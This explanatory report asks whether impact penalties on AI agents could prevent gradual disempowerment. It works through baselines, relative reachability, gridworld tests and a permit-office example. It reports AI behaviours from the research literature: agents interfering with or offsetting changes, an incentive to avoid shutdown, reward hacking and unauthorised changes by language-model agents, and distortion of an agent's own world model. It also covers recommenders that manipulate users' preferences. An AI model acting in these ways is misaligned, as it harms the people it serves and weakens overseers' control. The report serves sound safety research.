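# Can Low-Impact AI Design Prevent Gradual Disempowerment?

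## What are impact penalties and gradual disempowerment?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's objective in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. It is meant to make the agent do its task and leave everything else alone. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces human work and judgment. It can happen without an AI takeover. Human influence here means people's ability, individually or collectively, to change what these systems do.

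The two ideas developed separately. Researchers began to work out impact penalties around 2015, mostly with a single machine and a badly written goal in mind. Gradual disempowerment is a newer and more sociological concern. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, present it as an alternative to the familiar story of an abrupt AI takeover. By October 2026 it had reached general news audiences. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". An AI that changes very little seems unlikely to displace anybody, which raises the question of whether impact penalties could help prevent gradual disempowerment.

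### A penalty on side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task did not call for. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a cleaning robot has to move a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. The robot learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a numerical reward. Its reward depends only on where the box ends up, and going round the vase takes longer, so the robot will probably knock the vase over and break it.

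A designer who foresees the accident can subtract points for broken vases, but the agent could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such hazard in advance. If the objective covers only the box, an agent optimising it will accept a great deal of damage to the rest of the room for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty for changing the environment. They expect side effects to be bad on average, because the environment tends to reflect what people want and disruptions move it away from that state. They also point out that side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one good solution might work for many machines.

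Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already put the idea in a general form, with far more powerful systems in view. An AI told to make paperclips could take control of the Earth's resources in order to make more of them, and an AI told to filter spam could shut down the internet. Instead of listing everything such a system must not do, they give it this objective:

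U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the ordinary goal, such as making paperclips or catching spam. R is the penalty, which grows with the agent's impact on the world. The factor μ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task score, and U is the total the agent tries to maximize.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, with a maximum that the agent can easily come close to. Suppose u counted paperclips, and seizing a steelworks incurred a weighted penalty μR of one million. Using the steelworks to make two million extra paperclips would still raise the agent's score, and a more capable agent would find larger plans of the same kind. Now let u run from 0 to 1, with 0.95 for making the hundred paperclips somebody wanted, and set μ at 0.1. Bending wire at a bench might have an impact of R = 0.5, so that U = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Seizing the steelworks can raise u to 1 at most, so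 if its impact is R = 200, U is at most 1 − 20 = −19. Doing nothing scores about 0, so no plan whose weighted penalty exceeds 1 can beat it. μ still has to be chosen carefully, because a value near zero allows large plans and a very high one makes doing nothing the best option.

Most of the difficulty sits inside R. To compute it one needs a baseline, which is the state of the world with which the penalty compares the agent's results. One also needs a measure of deviation, which is a rule for turning the difference between the baseline and the actual outcome into a number. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the two parts out separately:

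R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b)

In this version, R is the whole reward rather than the penalty. The state of the world at time t is s_t, the designer's specified reward is R_spec, the baseline state is b, the measure of deviation is d, and λ replaces μ. Most penalties in the literature fit this pattern. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) also require the agent to have a model that can predict the effects of its actions.

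Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. Later authors prefer other baselines, and the choice matters for delegated work. Measuring deviation from the baseline is harder because, taken literally, every action changes everything. Small differences in the positions of particles compound, and chaotic processes such as the weather amplify them. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but in an election that close any small event could have caused it, so they do not want it to count as high impact.

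So they look for differences that one could predict beforehand, in features of the world that somebody has picked out. One of their proposals describes the world by the answers to millions or billions of unrelated questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V_w for one complete set of answers, X for the event that the AI comes on and ¬X for the event that it stays off. Then

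R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

which is the widest gap, across all possible sets of answers, between the probability with the AI on and the probability with it off. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing many of the answers. It is a slightly awkward fit with the general scheme, in which R is supposed to have no upper limit. A gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, and so with this measure μ would have to be large for the penalty to bite.

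Designers of impact penalties still want the AI to achieve its goals. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that prefers less disruptive ways of reaching a goal, or one that has a limited impact budget. Naiff and Goel explain that the approach attracts people because they hope "change little" will be easier to build into an AI than the full range of human values.

### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

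80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, restates the six-step case for gradual disempowerment in plain terms in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*. The first step is that large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are currently roughly aligned with human interests. Wars and pollution show that this alignment is imperfect, but people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under these systems, which suggests that on balance the systems serve them.

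People deliberately keep institutions fitted to human interests partly through explicit control, such as voting out a government or no longer buying from a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think that a good part of the fit is implicit. It arises without anyone designing it or voting for it, because institutions cannot run without human labour and thinking. A government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever its ministers feel about them. An employer has to offer terms that somebody will accept. Orders pass through clerks, police officers and soldiers, some of whom would refuse the worst ones.

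The third claim is that systems will be less aligned with human interests if AI reduces their reliance on human labour and thinking. For example, a government that gets its revenue from automated firms loses little when its citizens fall ill. Explicit control also weakens, though less directly. Consumers influence what is produced by spending money, and most of them earn that money by working, so they lose much of this influence if they lose their wages. Citizens without jobs can still vote, however, and a sceptic could reasonably hold that elections alone would keep a highly automated state responsive to them. The argument requires this view to be false, or at least doubtful. Its reason is that elections carry more weight when the government also depends on voters for work, taxes and obedience. This step seems to deserve the most scrutiny, and it is a question about political history as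 much as about AI.

The fourth claim is that AI systems may make things worse than the absence of people alone would. They can outcompete human workers partly because they pursue their instructions more ruthlessly. A loan officer sometimes bends a rule for a family in trouble, but an automated system instructed to maximise repayment won't unless someone designs it to. If the instructions are a poor proxy for what people need, carrying them out more effectively moves the results further from those needs.

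The fifth claim is that misalignment in one system can then spread to others. Powerful economic actors have long influenced governments, so an economy that has drifted away from human interests could cause legislation to do the same. The sixth and last claim is that the process could permanently disempower humanity or, in the extreme case, lead to extinction.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this account runs only one way, with each loss of influence making the next more likely and nothing pushing back. Jedlička argues that societies notice and interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it, so it is sociologically implausible that they would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. The objection has force against the last two claims, about spread and permanence, but less against the third. Some of the strongest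 forms of resistance, such as general strikes, rely on the economy needing people's labour, and AI would remove that need. People would still have other means, such as boycotts, votes and riots, and might well use them early, while their labour still counted. Neither account settles whether they would do so in time.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose human incomes double while the whole economy grows twentyfold. If those incomes were 60 per cent of the total before, they are 6 per cent afterwards. People can buy twice as much as before, but they have become minor participants in any contest where the larger sum wins, whether over land, lobbying or media attention. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even the basics,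 although the economy may be enormously rich. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because living standards, which are what most people watch, would be rising throughout. It could also lead to absolute disempowerment if people with little influence were unable to defend what they had.

Not everyone would call the relative case a disaster. 80,000 Hours says that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management, and that it is very unsure how likely the various scenarios are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI is not enough, and neither is delegation that people could still reverse.

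### Handovers that people ask for

In this report, a delegation is a person or organisation asking an AI to do work or make decisions that people used to handle. In the scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, a financial firm brings in trading systems that outperform its human traders, and politicians take on AI advisers who help them win elections. These early adopters succeed without experiencing any disempowerment, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls, and officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them.

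No AI in this story deceives anyone or seeks power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Armstrong and Levinstein's paperclip maker is an active case. It takes resources that nobody offered it, and an impact penalty is a sensible thing to try against that. The trading system is a passive case because it takes over only what the firm gives it.

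There is some evidence, on a small scale, of how people behave when they hand over their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. (Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.) The study looked for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But the users in the cases it found often wanted what they got. Some repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and appeared to send the replies with little or no change.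 In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than the baseline. A few users later expressed regret, including one who said "it wasn't me".

It is debatable how far this supports the larger argument. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, and they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. They also deny that deference or lost skill is disempowering in itself. On their account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no more disempowered than before. Their data also doesn't cover influence over governments or economies. The study does support the narrower claim that a person's request and approval are weak evidence that the handover left that person in charge.

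The same point is a problem for the concept of a side effect. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it," they write. When people delegate a task to AI, those closest to the change do like it, because they asked for it and it saves them money or trouble. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, each institution that stops needing people very slightly weakens the position of people in general, and the customer who gains from the handover bears almost none of that loss.

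### Two rival answers

One response is that designers have so far measured the wrong thing. Early penalties counted changes to things such as vases or the air pressure in Dhaka, and a better penalty could count changes in what people are able to do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) partly does this. It measures human power by people's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and builds an AI's objective from a fair aggregate of that power across people and over time. This aggregate is a goal for the AI to pursue, but a designer could also use a similar quantity to define a penalty. If an agent can predict that taking over a task will leave people less able to run their own affairs, its objective could in principle penalize that, which would give the agent a reason to do the work differently or leave part of it to people.

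The rival response is that the loss lies in incentives and coordination, which a per-agent penalty, one computed from a single agent's own actions and their effects, cannot reach. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes a similar argument about alignment in general. Alignment "does not compose", meaning that good behaviour in each agent does not add up to good behaviour in the group, let alone in a society where people and institutions react to what the agents do. In one example, anyone could always submit hundreds of comments or filings to a public consultation, but the labour involved kept the numbers down. Once AI removes most of that labour, permissible submissions can together overwhelm an office built to handle only as many as people would write themselves. The experiments Großmann cites are less decisive than this example because, as Großmann concedes,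 none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Großmann discusses side effects only briefly, granting that methods for avoiding them can work in controlled settings but holding that they are much harder to implement in open social ones.

Applied to delegation, the argument is that firms and governments hand work to AI because they benefit from it and expect their competitors to do the same. Automating one payroll department makes no measurable difference to human influence, so an accurate estimate of a single agent's impact could be practically zero every time, even as the total impact kept growing. A designer could then perfect the penalty in every agent on the market without changing people's reasons for delegating work to AI.

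## Why does a delegation that someone asked for escape the penalty?

Suppose clerks in a town office issue ten kinds of permit, and the manager asks an AI agent to take over one of them, food-stall licences. The agent does this competently and changes nothing else. The impact penalties that researchers have mostly used are zero or close to zero for this handover. This is partly because of choices designers made to stop the penalty from causing problems of its own, and partly because of how they define a side effect.

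### Baselines and reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. The stepwise inaction baseline is recalculated at every step. It is what would follow from the world as the agent's earlier actions have left it if the agent did nothing at that step only. "Nothing" means an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

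To measure the distance from the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which counts the states of the world that have become harder to reach:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(0, R(b; s) − R(c; s))

S is the set of possible states, |S| is their number, b is the baseline state and c is the current one. R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x, not the penalty as before. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. A finer, discounted version uses γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.951 and a state twenty steps away has 0.818. Because of the max, a state adds to the penalty only if it has become harder to reach. Krakovna and colleagues call the weight on this penalty β.

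### The permit office under each baseline

Suppose S contains just ten states, one for each kind of permit having been issued. The office can reach all ten with or without the handover, so every term is 1 − 1 = 0 and the penalty is zero. If the agent had wiped the only register of fishing permits, so that nobody could ever issue one again, one term would be 1 and d would be 0.1. If the agent issues a stall licence in one step where the clerk needed five, the discounted reachability of that state rises from 0.951 to 0.99, and the max sets that term to zero.

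Ten states may be too coarse, since they leave out who does the work. We can add an eleventh, in which a clerk has issued a stall licence. The agent could stop and the manager could give the clerk the job back, so this state is still reachable and the undiscounted penalty is still zero. Discounting adds a small penalty for delay. If it takes twenty steps to reinstate the clerk, who then needs the usual five, reachability falls from 0.951 to 0.778, and that loss of 0.173 averaged over eleven states is about 0.016. The penalty would grow if the clerk's skills faded in the meantime. It also depends on whose options are counted. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna describes relative reachability as a comparison of the options that the agent has, so a permit that only the AI can issue counts as fully reachable.

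The ten-state version gives zero under all three baselines. The baselines differ under a cruder measure, which counts the kinds of work that are done by someone different than in the baseline.

Under the starting-state baseline the count is 1, because clerks did all ten kinds of work on Monday morning and now do nine. This baseline therefore registers the handover, but it registers other changes too. If the designer also includes the files in the comparison, each licence issued and each fee collected counts as a departure from Monday morning. An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. One licence that nobody can un-issue makes that impossible and raises the penalty to its maximum, so a thousand licences incur the same penalty as one. The starting-state baseline also penalizes the agent for what other people do. If the clerks decide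 on Tuesday to merge two kinds of permit, the agent can lower its penalty by obstructing them.

The inaction baseline is harder to work out, because the manager, not the agent, moved the clerk. If the agent is installed but idle, the clerk may already be at another desk while stall applications pile up, until the manager reverses the decision. Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline in which nobody ever switched the AI on, which gives a cleaner comparison. The clerk would still be issuing stall licences (unless the manager would have bought another system anyway), and the count is 1. Lindner and colleagues note the difference between these two versions in a footnote, saying that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. When work is delegated, that influence may account for most of the agent's effect.

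Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero, because the manager's decision is already part of the world when the agent takes its first step, and one step of idleness would not bring the clerk back. If accepting the job counts as the agent's own action, the penalty is 1 on Monday, but from Tuesday onwards the baseline is an office in which an AI handles stall licences. If the manager hands over the other nine kinds of work during the next few years, each handover starts from a baseline that includes all the earlier ones. The penalty therefore never measures the difference from the office that clerks used to run, however much the small losses add up.

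Inaction also becomes a worse baseline as the town relies more on the agent, because the penalty then misses more of the agent's mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, once no clerk handles stall licences, applicants get no licence if the agent does nothing. If the agent wrongly turns down a trader, the trader has no licence either way, so the agent is not penalised for the error.

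### Sushi, vases and boxes

Designers had good reasons to stop measuring impact against the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate them with gridworlds, small grids that an agent moves through one square at a time. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent tries to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state can do better by knocking the dish off the belt before anyone eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent prevents a change it had no part in causing. The inaction baseline removes the incentive because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

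The inaction baseline has a different fault. In the second gridworld, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns its reward by lifting it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore scores highest by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents this by penalizing each change only once, when the agent makes it. A third gridworld tests the measure of deviation. A box blocks the way, and the agent can either push it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can still be moved.

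The agent in these experiments learned by keeping a table of how good each action was in each state. It practised for 10,000 episodes, with the last 1,000 free of random exploration, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. With no penalty at all, the agent scored 0.8 on the sushi, 0.98 on the vase and 0 on the box, so the first two tests mainly detect faults that a penalty introduces. Discounted relative reachability gave these results:

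| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | high | high |
| Inaction from the start | high | 0 | high |
| Stepwise inaction | high | high | high |

The unreachability measure scored 0 on the box with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction makes the earlier state unreachable and so incurs a similar penalty.

The tests favoured the penalties. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that led the agent to score best on a measure hidden from it. The designer of an office system has no such score to tune against. They also gave the agent a perfect simulator to predict the effects of inaction, and they say that the exact measure is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. The experiments are still convincing evidence that the choice of baseline changes behaviour.

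Interference is the part most relevant to delegation. Researchers wanted an agent that would not obstruct what people were already doing, so they excluded changes that people make themselves from the penalty. A manager's decision to reassign a clerk is such a change. An agent that tried to keep the office as it was would interfere with the manager, just as the gridworld agent interfered with the diner. The filter that stops the agent from interfering with the diner also keeps the manager's reorganisation out of the penalty.

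The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes an action only once and never penalizes inaction. But Krakovna herself came to doubt that all offsetting is bad. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posting as Vika (2020), she gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it on the way out. One remedy she discusses is to return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent only while the task stays done, so that it would lose the reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid being shut down, since it keeps receiving reward for as long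 as it runs. They conclude that the field still needs a baseline that permits useful offsetting and prevents harmful offsetting.

### What later tests count as damage

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) have since given the box puzzle to language models, though without an impact penalty. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, they turned the gridworlds into text and ran four models on them without explaining the aim or the scoring. All four did worse on the box puzzle's hidden score, which takes side effects into account, than on its visible score. GPT-5-mini averaged 34.8 hidden against 41.2 visible, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 22.8 against 32.3. Çağatan and Zhao put little emphasis on these gaps, which are small compared with those in some of their other environments.

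In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) used a version in which the short route earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones, while the careful route earns 43 of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made three rounds of attempts and wrote themselves instructions between rounds. When they had only their reward to go on, both typically ended up on the short route, and one of the resulting rules was "Never move away from the goal's direction." When they also received a bare warning after each dangerous step, both typically ended up on the careful route. This is encouraging for vases and boxes, since a model can work out a sensible rule from very little feedback. But somebody has to issue the warnings, and at the permit office the obvious person is the manager, who asked for the handover and would see nothing to warn about.

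Work on language-model agents has otherwise mostly tested for side effects, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes, whereas earlier reinforcement-learning research built penalties for them into training. One exception is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the older impact measures but replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during use. This yields formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. Adjusting the weight helps with setting β, but it has no effect if the quantity being weighted is zero.

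*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides the most direct recent measurement, using a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program counts any other change the agent makes as "collateral damage", apart from a small allowance for bookkeeping. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and if the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, this counts as collateral damage. Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2 per cent of the runs contained at least one unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked first, models went ahead 38.8 per cent of the time.

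The manager of the permit office has authorised the agent to decide every stall application, so all of its decisions are on the list, and subtracting the list leaves nothing. An agent could take over all ten kinds of work on these terms and keep a perfect record. It would be unfair to hold this against the benchmark, which is meant to catch agents that exceed their instructions, and the results suggest that many still do. But its definition makes explicit that a change somebody asked for isn't damage, which was only implied by the arithmetic of the earlier penalties.

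### Effects that belong to the task

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna defines an agent's side effect as an impact that is "unnecessary for achieving its objective". Krakovna and colleagues explain the distinction with a vase and an omelette. The agent can walk round the vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, and the penalty alone does not distinguish between them. The agent treats them differently because it weighs the penalty against the task reward. Suppose the detour loses the agent 1 point, breaking something loses it 5, and making the omelette earns it 50. The agent will then walk round the vase and break the eggs. If the designer raised the penalty above 50, the agent would leave the eggs unbroken and not make the omelette.

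Whether the clerk's lost role is more like the vase or the eggs depends on how the manager words the request. If the request is "take over the stall licences", the agent can't fulfil it while the clerk still decides them, so the displacement is necessary. If the request is "get stall licences out within two days", the agent might check the forms and draft decisions for the clerk to settle. Displacing the clerk would then be unnecessary, and so a side effect on Krakovna's definition. A penalty could in principle favour keeping the clerk, if its measure of deviation included the clerk's role. Low-impact design could therefore help where people ask for a result and leave the method open. There are fewer such cases than there seem to be, because managers often automate a desk to save the clerk's wages, which makes doing without the clerk part of the objective however they word the request.

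Lindner and colleagues put the same distinction in terms of rewards. They divide what a designer wants into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its environment in general, and they regard an impact penalty as a rough substitute for the second part. But a task's consequences are often the reason anyone wanted it done, and designers seldom reward them separately. A penalty that covers those consequences works against the task, as it did with the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal (the vase is intact) and would be free to undo what it did along the way (the door is open).

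This seems a sensible way to treat vases and doors. In the permit office, however, the clerk's empty desk is a consequence of reaching the goal, so an agent built on the causal proposal would leave it in place, as it would the intact vase. Offsetting was the only mechanism that might have led the agent to give work back. The better designers separate the task's consequences from unwanted side effects, the more reliably the handover escapes the penalty.

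Armstrong and Levinstein reach a similar exemption by a different method. They worry that a low-impact AI might be unable to do anything useful, because a desired result is also an impact. One of their solutions is to exclude the effects of the AI's output from the penalty. The penalty compares a world in which the AI is on and sends a message with a world in which the AI is off and some other source happens to send the same message. Whatever follows from the message itself is the same in both worlds, so it isn't penalized. They warn that this doesn't make the message any less dangerous. When the message is a batch of licensing decisions, the penalty also leaves out the effect on the clerk, whose decisions nobody needs any more.

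### Two possible repairs

One repair would be to add a fixed penalty for every kind of work that the agent takes over from a person, whether or not anyone asked it to. Suppose the penalty is 0.5, on a scale where automating dog licences is worth 0.2 to the office and automating planning permission for large buildings is worth 0.9. The agent will decline the dog licences and accept the planning decisions. A fixed penalty blocks the handovers that save least, and these may well be the ones that matter least to anybody's influence over the town. Raising the penalty to 1 would block both, but it would also block a night-time emergency line that no clerk wants to staff and, if a colleague used to read forms aloud to a blind clerk, software that does the same. The agent would then refuse to take over work, and the manager would have little reason to buy it.

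The penalty also misses work that people never did. If the town introduces an eleventh kind of permit and has the agent handle it from the first day, nobody has handed that work over. An office designed without clerks would therefore incur no penalty, while an older office would incur one for automating a single clerk's job.

The other repair is to change the baseline to a world in which people do the work. Armstrong and Levinstein come close to this in a variant of their exemption that holds the result fixed instead of the message. In their example, an AI gives stock-market advice, and the penalty compares a world where the AI is on and its owners get rich with one where it is off and they get rich anyway. In the office, the penalty would compare a world where the agent issues licences on time with one where the agent is off and the licences still come out on time. For now, a clerk would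 have to issue them in the second world, so the clerk's lost role would show up as a difference.

The measure of deviation determines what such a baseline would forbid. If every difference counts, the agent must avoid doing better than the clerk. Issuing a licence in a day is a deviation if the clerk took three weeks, and so is correcting a bias in the clerk's refusals. Armstrong and Levinstein notice a similar problem when the baseline is a person or chatbot answering in the AI's place, because the penalty then encourages the AI to imitate the substitute perfectly. A designer can avoid this by counting only losses, as relative reachability does. Faster licences then incur no penalty, and the main thing left to penalize is that the clerk no longer does the work, which brings us back to the first repair.

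A baseline that includes people must also specify which people, and at what date. In the comments under her 2020 post, Krakovna explains that a baseline should describe what happens by default, not what ought to happen, which would usually take human input specific to each setting. On the Monday of the handover, the two are the same, since clerks do the work by default. Ten years later the default may be another company's software, and the designers would have to fix a date and justify it to keep people in the baseline. A baseline fixed in 1950 would have included typists. A fixed date also brings back interference. If a clerk wants to retire, or the manager wants to close a desk that has no applicants, the office moves away from its staffed baseline, and the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing the change.

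A narrower version might avoid the worst of this by protecting only certain work, such as large planning decisions, and leaving dog licences to whoever handles them best. The designers would then need a reason to protect planning but not dog licences, and the reachability formula doesn't provide one because it gives every state the same weight.

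## Does it help to look beyond the end of the task?

When an AI agent takes over issuing stall licences, the clerk who used to do it may take a year or two to lose the skill. The council may take even longer to find that it can't change its licensing rules without help from the company that supplies the agent. An impact penalty can count these losses only if they occur within the period over which the agent adds up its score, and for most agents that period is short.

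### How far ahead a penalty reaches

Reinforcement learning usually divides an agent's experience into episodes, each of which is one run at the task. Nothing that happens after an episode ends affects the agent's score or penalty for that episode. In the permit office, an episode might be a single application or a day's work.

Designers usually also discount what happens within an episode, multiplying anything k steps ahead by γ^k. The finer version of relative reachability discounts distant states in the same way. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, a loss counts for 74 per cent of its size if it is a month away, 2.6 per cent if it is a year away, and about one 100-millionth if it is five years away.

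The stepwise baseline has a further problem with delay. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact at that moment, so there is nothing to penalize, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Their remedy is to simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline. The penalty compares the two simulations at every later step and gives step k a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. If a loss of size D begins n steps ahead and never ends, its contribution is

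(1 − γ) · Σ_{k≥n} γ^k · D = γ^n · D

With the same γ, a permanent loss that begins in five years therefore still has a weight of only 1 in 100 million.

These simulations also leave out much of what happens when people delegate work. In them, the agent takes one action and then stays idle, so, as Lindner and colleagues object, it can plan a jump but not the landing. The clerk's skill fades because the agent keeps issuing licences year after year. If the simulated agent issued one licence and stopped, the manager would presumably give the clerk the job back within weeks. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead, which would include the fading skill in the comparison if the simulation ran long enough.

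### One per cent a quarter

Suppose each quarter's delegations reduce people's remaining influence by 1 per cent. After twenty years, or eighty quarters, they have 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent, of their original influence left. The penalty should work best if a single agent does all the delegated work, each loss is immediate and the agent measures it correctly, so suppose all three are true. Each quarter's penalty is then μ × 0.01. If μ is 10, the agent accepts any quarter's work that is worth more than 0.1. If the work is worth 0.15, it accepts all eighty quarters.

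Adding up the losses would not change the agent's decision. The gains over twenty years come to 12 and the penalties to 8, so an agent that considered the whole programme at once would accept it too. Under a penalty proportional to the loss, losing half of all human influence counts as exactly fifty times as bad as losing 1 per cent. Losing half is probably much worse than that, because people who have lost half their influence have less left to win it back with.

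So suppose the penalty is 50 times the square of the loss. It is then 0.005 for a loss of 1 per cent and about 15 for a loss of 55 per cent. If the agent measures the loss from a fixed starting point, each quarter at first adds more to the penalty than the one before, and the agent refuses the twenty-first, when people still have 82 per cent of their influence. Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison leaves out earlier losses, so each quarter adds 0.005. The total for all eighty is 0.4, and the agent accepts every one.

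A fixed starting point brings back interference. Naiff and Goel add that undoing old changes can cause severe harm because people have since come to rely on them. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans over fixed-length windows and the baseline resets at the start of each one. In the example, even a five-year window would be too short. The penalty in the twentieth quarter is 0.147, just under the gain of 0.15, so the agent accepts everything in the window, and then the count restarts from zero.

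### A horizon of years

A designer could fix the baseline and make the agent look much further ahead. With γ at 0.9999 a day, a loss five years away keeps 83 per cent of its weight. Someone would then have to forecast how much influence the town's people will have in ten years, with and without the agent. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody could check the difference even afterwards.

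In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on simulated users. They trained a model on past interactions and used it to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then scored each recommender on how well its choices suited three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed from random recommendations. The forecasts correctly ranked a recommender penalized for shifting preferences against one with no penalty. But they overestimated the score of the one with no penalty, which had shifted users' preferences more, predicting 8.91 when the true score was 6.33. Carroll and colleagues could discover the error because they had written the simulated users themselves, a check that isn't available for a town.

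The forecast loss also has to be divided among the agents that contribute to it. As with the single payroll department, each agent's share is tiny. If ten thousand offices contribute equally to a 1 per cent loss of people's influence in a quarter, each agent's share is one millionth of that influence. It may even be zero. Suppose the region's training course for clerks closes once too few offices send anyone. Removing any one agent wouldn't keep the course open, although all of them together closed it. If the designers instead counted the whole loss against every agent, they would count it ten thousand times and stop almost all delegation, including the useful kind.

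A long horizon also gives the agent a reason to manage people. If its penalty depends on a forecast of how much influence humans will lose, anything that lowers the forecast loss raises its score. It could help clerks stay in practice, as the designers want, but it could also keep a clerk on to sign decisions that nobody reads, or persuade the council to count those signatures as human control. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could also distort its own model of the world until its impact appeared low. They think this incentive is stronger than the better-known incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model would also free the agent to pursue its ordinary goals.

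*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows how a longer horizon can create such incentives. In one example, Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. A recommender that pushes him towards becoming one scores −100 at the first step, because Bob still objects, and 100 at every later step, because by then he approves. The total is −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three, so a recommender that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The paper proves more generally that if a change is irreversible and the changed person would yield a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, then changing them is optimal over a long enough horizon.

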